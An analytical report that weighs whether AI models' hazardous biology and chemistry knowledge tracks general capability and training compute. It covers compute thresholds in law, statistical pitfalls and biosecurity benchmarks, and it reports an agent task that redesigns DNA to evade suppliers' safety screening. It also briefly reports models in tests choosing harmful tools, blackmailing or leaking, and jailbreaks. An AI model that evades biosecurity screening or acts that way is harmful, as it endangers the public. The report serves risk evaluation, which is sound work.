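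Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 304 hazard-specific questions than on the whole bank, and the largest drop was 7.3 points. Only GPT-4o scored higher on the hazard-specific questions, by 1.3 points. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets (rank correlation 0.93). GPT-5.5 led on the whole bank and DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the hazard-specific questions, but the 1.3-point lead on the latter was well within the error of a 304-question test.

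Scores changed more on the 138 enabling questions, where accuracy averaged 9.7 points lower than on the full bank. The drop was 16.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14.8 for Kimi K3, but only 1.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rank correlation with the full bank, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.83. General proficiency in science therefore overstates how much most of these models know about the more dangerous material, by an amount that varies between models.

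A bank of science questions is still not a general capability index. Epoch AI's September figures cover eleven of the twelve models, if we take the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing ranks on the ECI with ranks on FUSE gives these correlations:

| FUSE questions | Number of questions | Rank correlation with the ECI, 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bank | 3,773 | 0.95 |
| Hazard-specific | 304 | 0.79 |
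| Enabling | 138 | 0.71 |

The correlation falls as the questions become more hazardous, as we would expect if general capability mostly predicts background science. But the more hazardous sets also have fewer questions, which makes their scores noisier, so the correlation would fall even if hazard made no difference. The standard error of a model's score is about 2.6 points on the 304 questions and about 4 points on the 138. The whole bank may also correlate more strongly with the ECI because both use questions from GPQA.

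Much of the remaining agreement depends on three old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, which come last on every measure. Among the other eight, the correlation between the ECI and hazard-specific accuracy is only about 0.44. Their hazard-specific scores are all between 72% and 79%, so errors of 2.6 points can easily reorder them. These results suggest that hazardous knowledge still separates weak models from strong ones, but that this test can't reliably rank the strong ones. The test also measures knowledge of chemistry more than biology, because 265 of the 304 questions are about chemistry.

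Refusals may also have affected some of these scores. FUSE uses written answers and counts an empty reply as wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the biology questions, below the 84.7% of the older Claude Opus 4.5, even though the newer model's ECI is nearly 8 points higher. In a separate part of the study, both models returned nothing in more than three quarters of the turns, apparently because a filter blocked the replies. If filters also blocked some of the biology questions, the newer model could know more and still score lower. The correlation stays at 0.79 when all three Claude Opus models are left out, so this problem probably does not explain the overall result.

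### Training compute as a predictor

When developers do not publish a model's training compute, researchers usually estimate it from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

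Ren and colleagues used published compute figures where these existed and this formula elsewhere, which gave them estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute's correlations with WMDP scores range from 0.83 in chemistry to 0.91 in biology, about as high as the general score's. The compute correlation is slightly higher in biology, but it covers fewer models, so this doesn't show that compute is the better predictor.

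The correlations with compute and with the general score are also not independent evidence. Compute and the general score put the base models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.965), so any measure that closely followed one would also closely follow the other.

That near-identity was partly specific to the period. Compute predicts ability well when developers use similar training methods and differ mainly in scale. The models of 2023 and early 2024 fit this description fairly well, and their training compute varied roughly a thousandfold, enough to outweigh most differences in method.

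### Why the link with compute has probably loosened

Reasoning training is one reason to expect a weaker link today. To make a reasoning model, developers usually take an existing model and train it further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding chains of steps that lead to correct answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this extra training can greatly improve performance with very little data and compute.

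DeepSeek-V3, for example, was released in December 2024 and has an ECI of 133. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base and released less than a month later, has an ECI of 140. An estimate based on parameters and training tokens would give the two models nearly the same compute because they share the original training run.

Epoch AI has measured how much faster the frontier moved once reasoning models appeared. It fitted one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that were the best of their kind on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 ECI points a year and the second by 14. The 7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

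The division is a little rough, since Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. But the faster trend has continued. Extending the second line to early November 2026 gives a predicted record of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, though Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index by then. Neither line accounts for compute, and developers spent more on training over these years, so the change from 6 to 14 points does not by itself show how much of the gain came from new methods. The DeepSeek pair is more direct evidence of that.

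A second reason is the computation a model uses after training. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select one, and either can raise its score without changing its parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how governments might regulate this computation, suggests that an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, not experimental results. Still, one trained model can now have several hazard scores for the same training compute, depending on how much computation the tester lets it use.

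Distillation also weakens the link to training compute. It trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model benefits from computation that the formula assigns to the larger model. Distillation, better data and reasoning training help explain how small models have overtaken much larger predecessors. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has an ECI of 142, while Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, has thirteen times as many parameters and an ECI of 129.

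Finally, training-compute figures have become harder to find. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not necessarily disclose a model's training compute, or even track it exactly. Ren and colleagues lacked figures for five of their 26 chat models, even though those were open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. For the closed models that now lead most rankings, outsiders have to guess both numbers in the formula. Compute probably still separates very small models from very large ones, but a correlation of 0.91 from 2024 should not be assumed to hold for 2026 models.

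### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments wrote compute thresholds into their rules when hazardous knowledge still appeared to follow training compute closely. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The largest developers of models above that threshold must publish a safety framework.

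The figure of 10²⁶ also appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that the order justified its rules by the danger of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, but based the threshold on compute, an input to training. They attribute this choice largely to convenience, since officials can count chips, license their export and inspect data centres, while intent and eventual use are hard to measure. Research on scaling had also shown that performance rises predictably with compute, so a single number seemed a reasonable summary of how advanced a model was.

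The case for a compute threshold is strongest when it is used only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Beyond Training* takes this view, describing compute thresholds as useful for identifying potentially capable models, but as necessary rather than sufficient. The 2024 correlations support the idea that models trained with far less compute than frontier models had much less hazardous knowledge.

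The main danger with any such filter is that it misses a model, which becomes more likely as the link between compute and capability weakens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. Gemma 4 31B scores much higher on the ECI but would need about 54 trillion tokens, more than three times as many, to reach the same threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models each year, as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Lowering it would help for a time, but it would also catch many models that are not particularly capable.

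Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using extra computation when the model is run (inference compute). It also finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any obligation to inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's potential. This would be difficult because the amount depends on each user's choices and isn't known when the developer finishes training.

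Gupta and Reddie go further and reject the premise that danger grows with training compute. They point to the Ukrainian military's use of small models with millions of parameters on modest hardware, and to a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to find radar and missile components on naval destroyers. Neither needs anything like 10²⁵ FLOP. These cases show that a compute threshold does not cover all dangerous AI, but they concern specialised military systems that no general capability index covers either. They are therefore weak evidence on whether more training compute increases a language model's knowledge of pathogens. Their argument about DeepSeek-R1 is more relevant because it concerns a leading language model, which DeepSeek trained on chips that complied with American export controls.

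As a remedy, Gupta and Reddie want regulators to judge systems by demonstrated performance, using benchmarks that evaluators keep up to date. EU law already allows something similar. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and it may consider criteria such as the model's benchmark results and number of users.

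## When is a high correlation misleading?

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between hazardous knowledge and general capability in one set of models, tested in one way. With other models or test conditions, the correlation could be much higher or lower, even if the two abilities were linked in exactly the same way. Release date probably distorts the correlation most, because newer models are better at nearly everything.

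### Comparing old models with new ones

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Eight models belong to two generations, and each pair of numbers gives a model's general index and its hazard score in percent:

| Generation | Models (general index, hazard score) |
|---|---|
| Older | (130, 20), (130, 24), (134, 20), (134, 24) |
| Newer | (150, 60), (150, 64), (154, 60), (154, 64) |

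The Pearson correlation across all eight models is about 0.98, but it is zero within each generation. The older models have an average hazard score of 22% at index values of both 130 and 134, and the newer models average 62% at both 150 and 154. The whole correlation comes from the gap between the generations. The Spearman correlation is lower, at 0.80, but would still look like strong evidence of a link.

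The best straight line through all eight points rises by 1.9 percentage points for each point of the index, so it predicts that a model at 154 will score nearly 8 percentage points higher on the hazard test than a model at 150, when the actual difference is zero. The correlation of 0.98 correctly describes progress between generations, but it would not help a developer decide which of two new models needs closer testing.

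Epoch AI also warns that, in its own data, benchmarks with results spread over many years tend to show higher correlations, because models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. For example, the time-horizon test from METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI models work autonomously, has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

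*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimated how much of the agreement between general benchmarks comes from release date. It fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlated the residuals. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the trend lowered the first principal component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, which means much of the agreement did not depend on release date.

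*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made the same kind of adjustment to 96 entries from a public leaderboard. The largest factor's share of the variance common to the twelve benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Neither study included hazard tests, but a hazard score that has risen steadily would probably also lose some of its correlation with general capability after this adjustment.

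Comparing only models of the same age can make a real link look weak, because their general scores differ less. If the relationship and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation across the full range of models, and u is the spread of general scores in the narrower group divided by their spread in the full range. With r = 0.9 and u = 1/3, r′ is only about 0.57. The slope of the line is a useful check because narrowing the range does not change it on average. In the invented example, the slope within each generation is zero, so the narrow range can't explain the missing correlation.

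### Related models and small panels

Models from one family share much of their training data and methods, and some leaderboards list the same model several times at different reasoning settings. These related entries add points to the plot but little independent evidence. For a correlation of 0.8 across 24 independent models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.59 to 0.91. If the 24 are six families of four nearly identical models, they give about as much evidence as six models, and the interval widens to about −0.03 to 0.98.

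Even a few duplicate entries can change the results. When Zhu kept one entry per model, which cut the total from 96 to 89, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the reduction from adjusting for date grew from 14.9 points to 24.1. Researchers can check for this problem by keeping one model from each family, or by calculating the uncertainty from repeated random samples of whole developers instead of individual models.

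A panel of independent models can still be too small. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. These benchmarks measure safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful tasks or recognises risky behaviour, rather than hazardous ability, but small samples cause the same problem for both kinds of test.

In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. In AgentHarm, another of the four, a model gets harmful tasks and scores as safer the less of them it completes. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets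 of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of them, which is about what chance would produce with two unrelated rankings.

The audit also compared R-Judge with MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, which is closer to comparing a hazard score with a general index. The correlation between recognising harmless records and MMLU scores was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 when the sample grew to 20. With only the first nine, the link to general capability would have looked strong.

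Small panels can also miss real correlations. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with 18 models, their study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62. A statistically non-significant result in a panel this small is therefore weak evidence that a hazard score is independent of general capability.

### Scores near the floor or ceiling

A test can rank models reliably only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. The invented benchmark from earlier, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, gives a predicted score of 32% at an ECI of 145 and 68% at 155. At ECIs of 110 and 120, the predicted scores are 0.2% and 1.1%. On a test with 100 questions, that is a difference of less than one question, so the order of the weaker models would depend largely on chance. The same problem occurs when scores are near 100%.

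*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. According to Zhu, the analysis found that nearly half of the 60 were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be.

The jailbreak test in Wang and colleagues' audit shows how a ceiling can weaken a correlation. With a single jailbreak method (a way of prompting a model to get round its refusals), 11 of the 22 models refused every request and tied for the top safety score. The correlation between this test and AgentHarm, adjusted for general knowledge, was 0.50. Averaging over three methods left no model at the ceiling, and the correlation rose to 0.72.

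Saturation also makes it hard to tell whether abilities are really becoming less correlated. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models have become more specialised. That may be right, but by then the best models were scoring close to the maximum on some of these older benchmarks, which would lower the correlations anyway. Four models are also far too few for a firm conclusion, as Krakauer acknowledges.

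A saturated hazard test can still correlate strongly with general capability if the panel includes enough weak models. A researcher can recalculate the correlation using only the models that score between, say, 5% and 95% on the test, and report how many remain. Epoch AI has used those limits for its domain indices, requiring a model to score within them on at least two benchmarks in the field.

Another check is to split a test's questions into two random halves and see whether both halves rank the models the same way. If they don't, the test is too noisy to correlate highly with anything else. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the halves agreed closely on every test with enough questions to split properly, so noise in the questions probably didn't cause the benchmarks to disagree.

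### Missing scores and shared benchmarks

Researchers sometimes estimate a missing score from a model's other results, which can inflate the correlation they are trying to measure. Suppose the hazard and general scores of 20 models have a correlation of 0.6, and another 20 models, with a similar spread of general scores, have no hazard scores. If a researcher fills the gaps with predictions from a straight line fitted to the first 20, the new points all lie exactly on that line, and the correlation across the 40 models rises to about 0.73 without any new test results.

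Leaving out incomplete models avoids this problem, but the remaining models may not be typical. Zhu did not fill in missing scores, and only 96 of the leaderboard's 548 entries had complete results, so the findings describe models that someone had chosen to test on all twelve benchmarks. For hazard tests, that choice often depends on general capability, since developers may skip the tests for models with modest general scores. A model that is weak in general but unusually strong at a hazardous task might then never enter the data, and the correlation would look stronger than it is.

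The rate of failed test runs can also correlate with capability. On InjecAgent, another benchmark in Wang and colleagues' audit, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and tended to be higher for models with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.55). A score based only on usable outputs therefore leaves out more of the weaker models' attempts.

Two models had no AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried all 101 possible scores for each, in all 10,201 combinations. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, which supports a positive link among these models, but for some combinations the uncertainty interval included zero.

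Two scores also correlate more highly when they share tests. If a general index is the plain average of m unrelated tests with equal variance, each test has a correlation of 1/√m with the index only because the index includes it. That is 0.5 with four tests and 0.16 with 41. The ECI is not a plain average, but the comparison suggests overlap matters most for models with few results, and Epoch AI accepts models with as few as four. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is less exposed to this problem because it adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks.

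A researcher can remove the overlap by recalculating the general index without the hazard test. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of economically useful work, predicting each from the other eleven tests. The average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the variance in the left-out scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. But the eleven still included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a stricter test. The equivalent stricter test for a cyber benchmark would remove every cyber benchmark from the general index.

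### Different tools and token budgets

A model's score depends on the tools it has and on how many tokens it can use to answer. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 60% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition with extended reasoning and 30% without it. The same change of settings can also raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its score on the competition problems from 33.3% to 76.7%, but lowered its score on GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, from 33.9% to 26.1%.

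Testers can get different results even on the same questions. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs.

Differences in test set-up matter when the general and hazard scores come from different sources. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort settings and service providers. If a hazard evaluator runs the model with little reasoning or poor tools, the model will look weaker at the hazardous task than its general capability predicts, though the set-up may explain the whole gap.

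Differences in test set-up can also strengthen a correlation. If developers of the strongest models also give them the best tools and largest budgets on both general and hazard tests, the scores will rise together. Evaluators can avoid this by testing every model under the same conditions and using the same settings for both kinds of test. They may also need to test each model at several budgets, because a limit that is ample for one model may cut another off mid-task.

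### Tests that mix ability with refusal

If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, its scores reflect both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Suppose three models take a hazard test. The first can answer 40% of the questions and refuses none, the second can answer 60% and refuses a third of all questions, and the third can answer 80% and refuses half. If the refusals are spread evenly across the questions, all three models score 40%, so the scores show no relationship with ability even though the third model can answer twice as many questions as the first.

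Refusals can hide ability when developers train their most capable models to refuse more often. The biology and chemistry tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* are meant to measure both hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse, so a single score would be hard to interpret. Refusals also affect SecureBio's biology data.

A weak model can score well on a safety test by failing at its tasks. AgentHarm, for example, counts an unsuccessful attempt at a harmful task as safe. In Wang and colleagues' panel of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Its AgentHarm score alone does not show whether it refused the harmful tasks or tried and failed. Reporting refusals, failed attempts and successes separately would distinguish the two.

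The scoring formula can also reward a model for favouring one answer rather than for judging well. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. The choice of formula also affects the correlation with general capability. Across the same 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as such.

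PropensityBench largely separates willingness from ability, since a model can complete each task with either a safe or a harmful tool. Across 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality, as measured by LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. Under pressure, two strong models were at opposite ends of the scale, with OpenAI's o3 choosing the harmful tool in 10.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%.

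PropensityBench's correlation of 0.10 is compatible with the much higher correlation Ren and colleagues found for hazardous knowledge, because PropensityBench measures models' choices rather than their knowledge. For the same reason, the 0.10 is not evidence that dangerous capabilities are independent of general capability. It is also too uncertain to support the claim that capability and safety are "largely decoupled", since the 95% interval with 12 models is about −0.50 to 0.64.

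Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between ability and behaviour. General knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the panel grew from 21 models to 40, the latter correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change was too uncertain to show a real difference between the panels.

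### Adjusting for date and examining individual models

Partial correlation measures how two scores relate after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. With general capability x, hazard score y and release date t, the formula is

r(xy, adjusted for t) = (r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √[(1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)]

In the example with eight models, generation can stand in for release date. Generation has a correlation of 0.981 with the general index and 0.995 with the hazard score. The unrounded product of these two correlations equals the correlation between the scores, about 0.976, so the partial correlation controlling for generation is zero.

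Real data would rarely give such a clean result, and the adjusted correlation can be sensitive to how strongly the scores correlate with release date. Suppose a hazard score has a correlation of 0.87 with general capability, and both have a correlation of 0.8 with release date. The partial correlation, which adjusts for release date, is then 0.64. If both correlations with date are 0.9 instead, it is 0.32. A study should therefore report all three correlations along with the adjusted figure.

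The adjusted figure is also narrower. It measures whether more capable models have higher hazard scores than less capable models released at about the same time. Zhu points out that adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. If hazard scores have risen because models became more capable in general, a partial correlation will understate that link. It would therefore be wrong to treat the adjusted correlation as the true one and the original as an error.

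A straight-line adjustment for time also works less well if the pace of progress changes. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared, so a single line through the whole period would leave some of the time trend in the data. Comparing models released within a few months of one another avoids having to choose a line, but it leaves fewer models to compare and a narrower range of ability.

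Researchers can also compare models within one family or with similar training. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about Ren and colleagues' study, a reader objected that newer models may differ in their safety training as well as their capability. For example, if developers started removing weapons knowledge from new models, the correlation between capability and hazardous knowledge could reverse. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations do not show causation and said the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even models from the same family.

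Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a result depends on a single company's models. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer they left out. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, stayed between 0.66 and 0.82. The second result is much more trustworthy, at least for these developers.

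Even a reliable correlation describes only the panel as a whole, so a study should also report each model's residual with an interval. Suppose a model's ECI predicts a hazard score of 62%, but the model scores 70% on 300 questions, giving a residual of +8 points. If the ECI has a 90% interval of plus or minus 3 points, and the hazard test follows the same invented curve as before, the residual's 90% interval is about −3 to +19 points. The model may be unusually strong at the hazardous task, or its ECI may just be slightly underestimated.

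In a panel of 40 models that all follow the general trend, about four would, by chance, have residuals whose 90% intervals exclude zero. A surprising result for one model is therefore a reason to retest that model, preferably with new questions, before concluding that its hazardous ability departs from the trend.

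## Do biological evaluation scores rise with general capability?

General capability predicted scores on WMDP's biology questions well in 2024, but those questions mostly test recall. A model could know a lot of virology and still be unable to help someone work out why a cell culture died. Newer tests are closer to practical work, and SecureBio collects many of them on a public dashboard that covers nine model companies and more than three years of releases. SecureBio runs each test in the same configuration for every model, so differences in set-up should explain less of the gap between two scores than they do elsewhere.

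### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio combines results from several of these benchmarks into the Bio Capabilities Index (BCI), using the same method as the ECI. SecureBio's August 2026 essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the benchmarks as ranging from help with laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. Two tests on the dashboard match that description: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, and ABC-Bench, in which AI agents complete molecular biology tasks on a computer.

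The BCI and the ECI have both risen clearly over successive generations of models, but a shared upward trend is weak evidence of a close link. Neither the dashboard's launch announcement nor the August essay reports a correlation between the BCI and a general index. The closest substitute is a SecureBio researcher's informed impression, which is not a measurement. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) told an audience that evaluation trends in other fields seemed to line up with those in biology, so anyone with a sense of where AI was heading could probably apply it to biology too.

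The August essay also has a chart relating cyber capability to biological capability. SecureBio takes the relationship as a sign that biology will follow the same path as cyber, where governments were unprepared for the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find and exploit software weaknesses. SecureBio doesn't quantify the relationship in the text, and an upward slope alone doesn't show whether biology trails cyber or by how long.

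SecureBio also expects the danger to be harder to recognise in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyber experts had spent years describing the milestones that would make a model useful in real operations. Help with biology is more likely to increase gradually, with no single score at which a model becomes dangerous.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT has 322 questions, many with an image. Each describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and the model must select all the correct answers. SecureBio aimed the test at practical methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore reflects skills that a vaccine researcher would also need. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most common public benchmarks in developers' biological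 risk assessments.

Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that matched each one's expertise.

Scores have climbed steadily since then. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in late 2025, according to *Biological weapons development* on TakeoverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November flagship, which is roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and level with Claude Opus 5.5.

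GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which SecureBio revised to make shortcuts harder. If the model had relied heavily on cues in the wording of the original questions, it should have scored lower on the revised ones.

The best VCT scores rose by about 17 percentage points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 11 a year. The best ECI scores rose by about 14 points a year over much the same period, so each ECI point at the frontier came with roughly 0.8 of a percentage point on the VCT. Scores on WeirdML, the machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, rise faster, by about 2 percentage points per ECI point near the middle of its range. If the VCT's rate also held between models of the same age, a 4-point ECI lead would predict a VCT lead of only about 3 percentage points, which a small difference in training or test settings could easily cancel.

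The rise looks much larger over a longer period. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled in three years, according to *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), which covers 27 models and eight benchmarks.

### Do the rankings match?

The VCT broadly agrees with general rankings. The leading models of 2026 score higher on it than those of 2025, and its recent leaders come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have also held top places on the ECI. The agreement is less reliable for models that rank close together, even within one company and one subject.

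SecureBio has three other knowledge tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on pathogens of high concern, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers standard laboratory methods, and World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. Successive OpenAI models did not improve on all of them:

| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
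|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | about 54% | about 3 points higher |
| HPCT | 64.7% | no new record | slightly higher |
| MBCT | 56.2% | about 60% | lower |
| WCB | 53.2% | about 68% | lower |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer flagship, scored lower than its predecessor on two of the four tests. Biology scores could still correlate strongly with general capability overall, but these results make a small general advance a poor guide to how any particular biological skill has changed.

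Some of the comparisons are also unreliable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model about nine points above GPT-5.5 on WCB, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April, and the older GPT-5.4 had scored 57.2%. GPT-5.5 therefore ranks above GPT-5.4 by the implied score but below it by the April score. The released GPT-5.5 may have differed from the version SecureBio tested first, or the test set-up may have changed.

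Saturated questions also make models harder to rank. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology benchmarks for the research institute RAND. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, while recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Two models could therefore have similar total scores but differ considerably on the hardest tasks, and a correlation calculated from the totals would not show that difference.

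### From answering questions to completing tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on what they know. Eight models worked as agents, with a command line and biology software, on three tasks. In the first, the agent had to design short pieces of DNA that a standard method could join into a longer sequence. In the second, it had to write code for a laboratory robot to do the joining. In the third, it had to redesign DNA so that suppliers' safety screening would fail to recognise it. A program graded the results and gave partial credit.

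Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, who also had at least two years of programming, attempted the same tasks without AI. They had up to five hours for each.

| Task | Experts' average | Models' scores | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 70–100% | 8 |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51–100% | 8 |
| Evading screening | 22% | 39–78% | 4 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on evading screening to the lack of a published procedure. That task requires some biological creativity, whereas the first two follow well-documented methods. Four models refused in all or nearly all of their screening attempts, so the ranges in the table's upper two rows cover a different set of models from the screening range. But scores also fall among the four models that complied, which averaged 85% on designing DNA pieces, 70% on programming the robot and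 55% on evading screening.

The screening task could also be harder or graded more strictly. The human scores offer a rough check, since the experts did about as well on it as on programming the robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* calls it the task where people were most competitive. Claude Sonnet 4 beat only about half of the experts on it, compared with about nine in ten on each of the other two tasks.

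These comparisons probably overstate the models' ability relative to the experts'. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand instead of writing a script. Some experts lost marks for programming errors.

The reliance on code also complicates the link to general capability. Models that program better will do better on a biology task that is largely programming, and general indices already include programming. SecureBio's ReproBAIT relies even more on code, since the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. A strong correlation between ReproBAIT and the ECI would be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about skill in virology.

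Yet two of ABC-Bench's tasks, designing DNA pieces and programming the robot, rank its eight models very differently. The rank correlation between them, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.35. Claude Sonnet 4 came second on the first task and last on the other. If both tasks tracked general capability in this group as closely as WMDP's biology questions did in 2024 (a rank correlation of 0.87), their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.51. So at least one of them must track general capability less closely here.

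That result is weak evidence about models other than these eight. The correlation of −0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.47, and each score averages only ten runs. Three Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at designing DNA pieces, so their scores come only from the remaining attempts. Excluding those three leaves only five models, with a correlation of about −0.2.

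### How refusals distort the scores

Some newer models have a lower BCI than older models from the same family because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks, and the index counts those refusals against them. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, a model with an ability of 160 would score about 82%. If it refused 40% of the tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, its score would fall to 49% and its estimated ability to about 150, even though its skill had not changed. SecureBio finds that the frontier has kept rising even with refusals counted.

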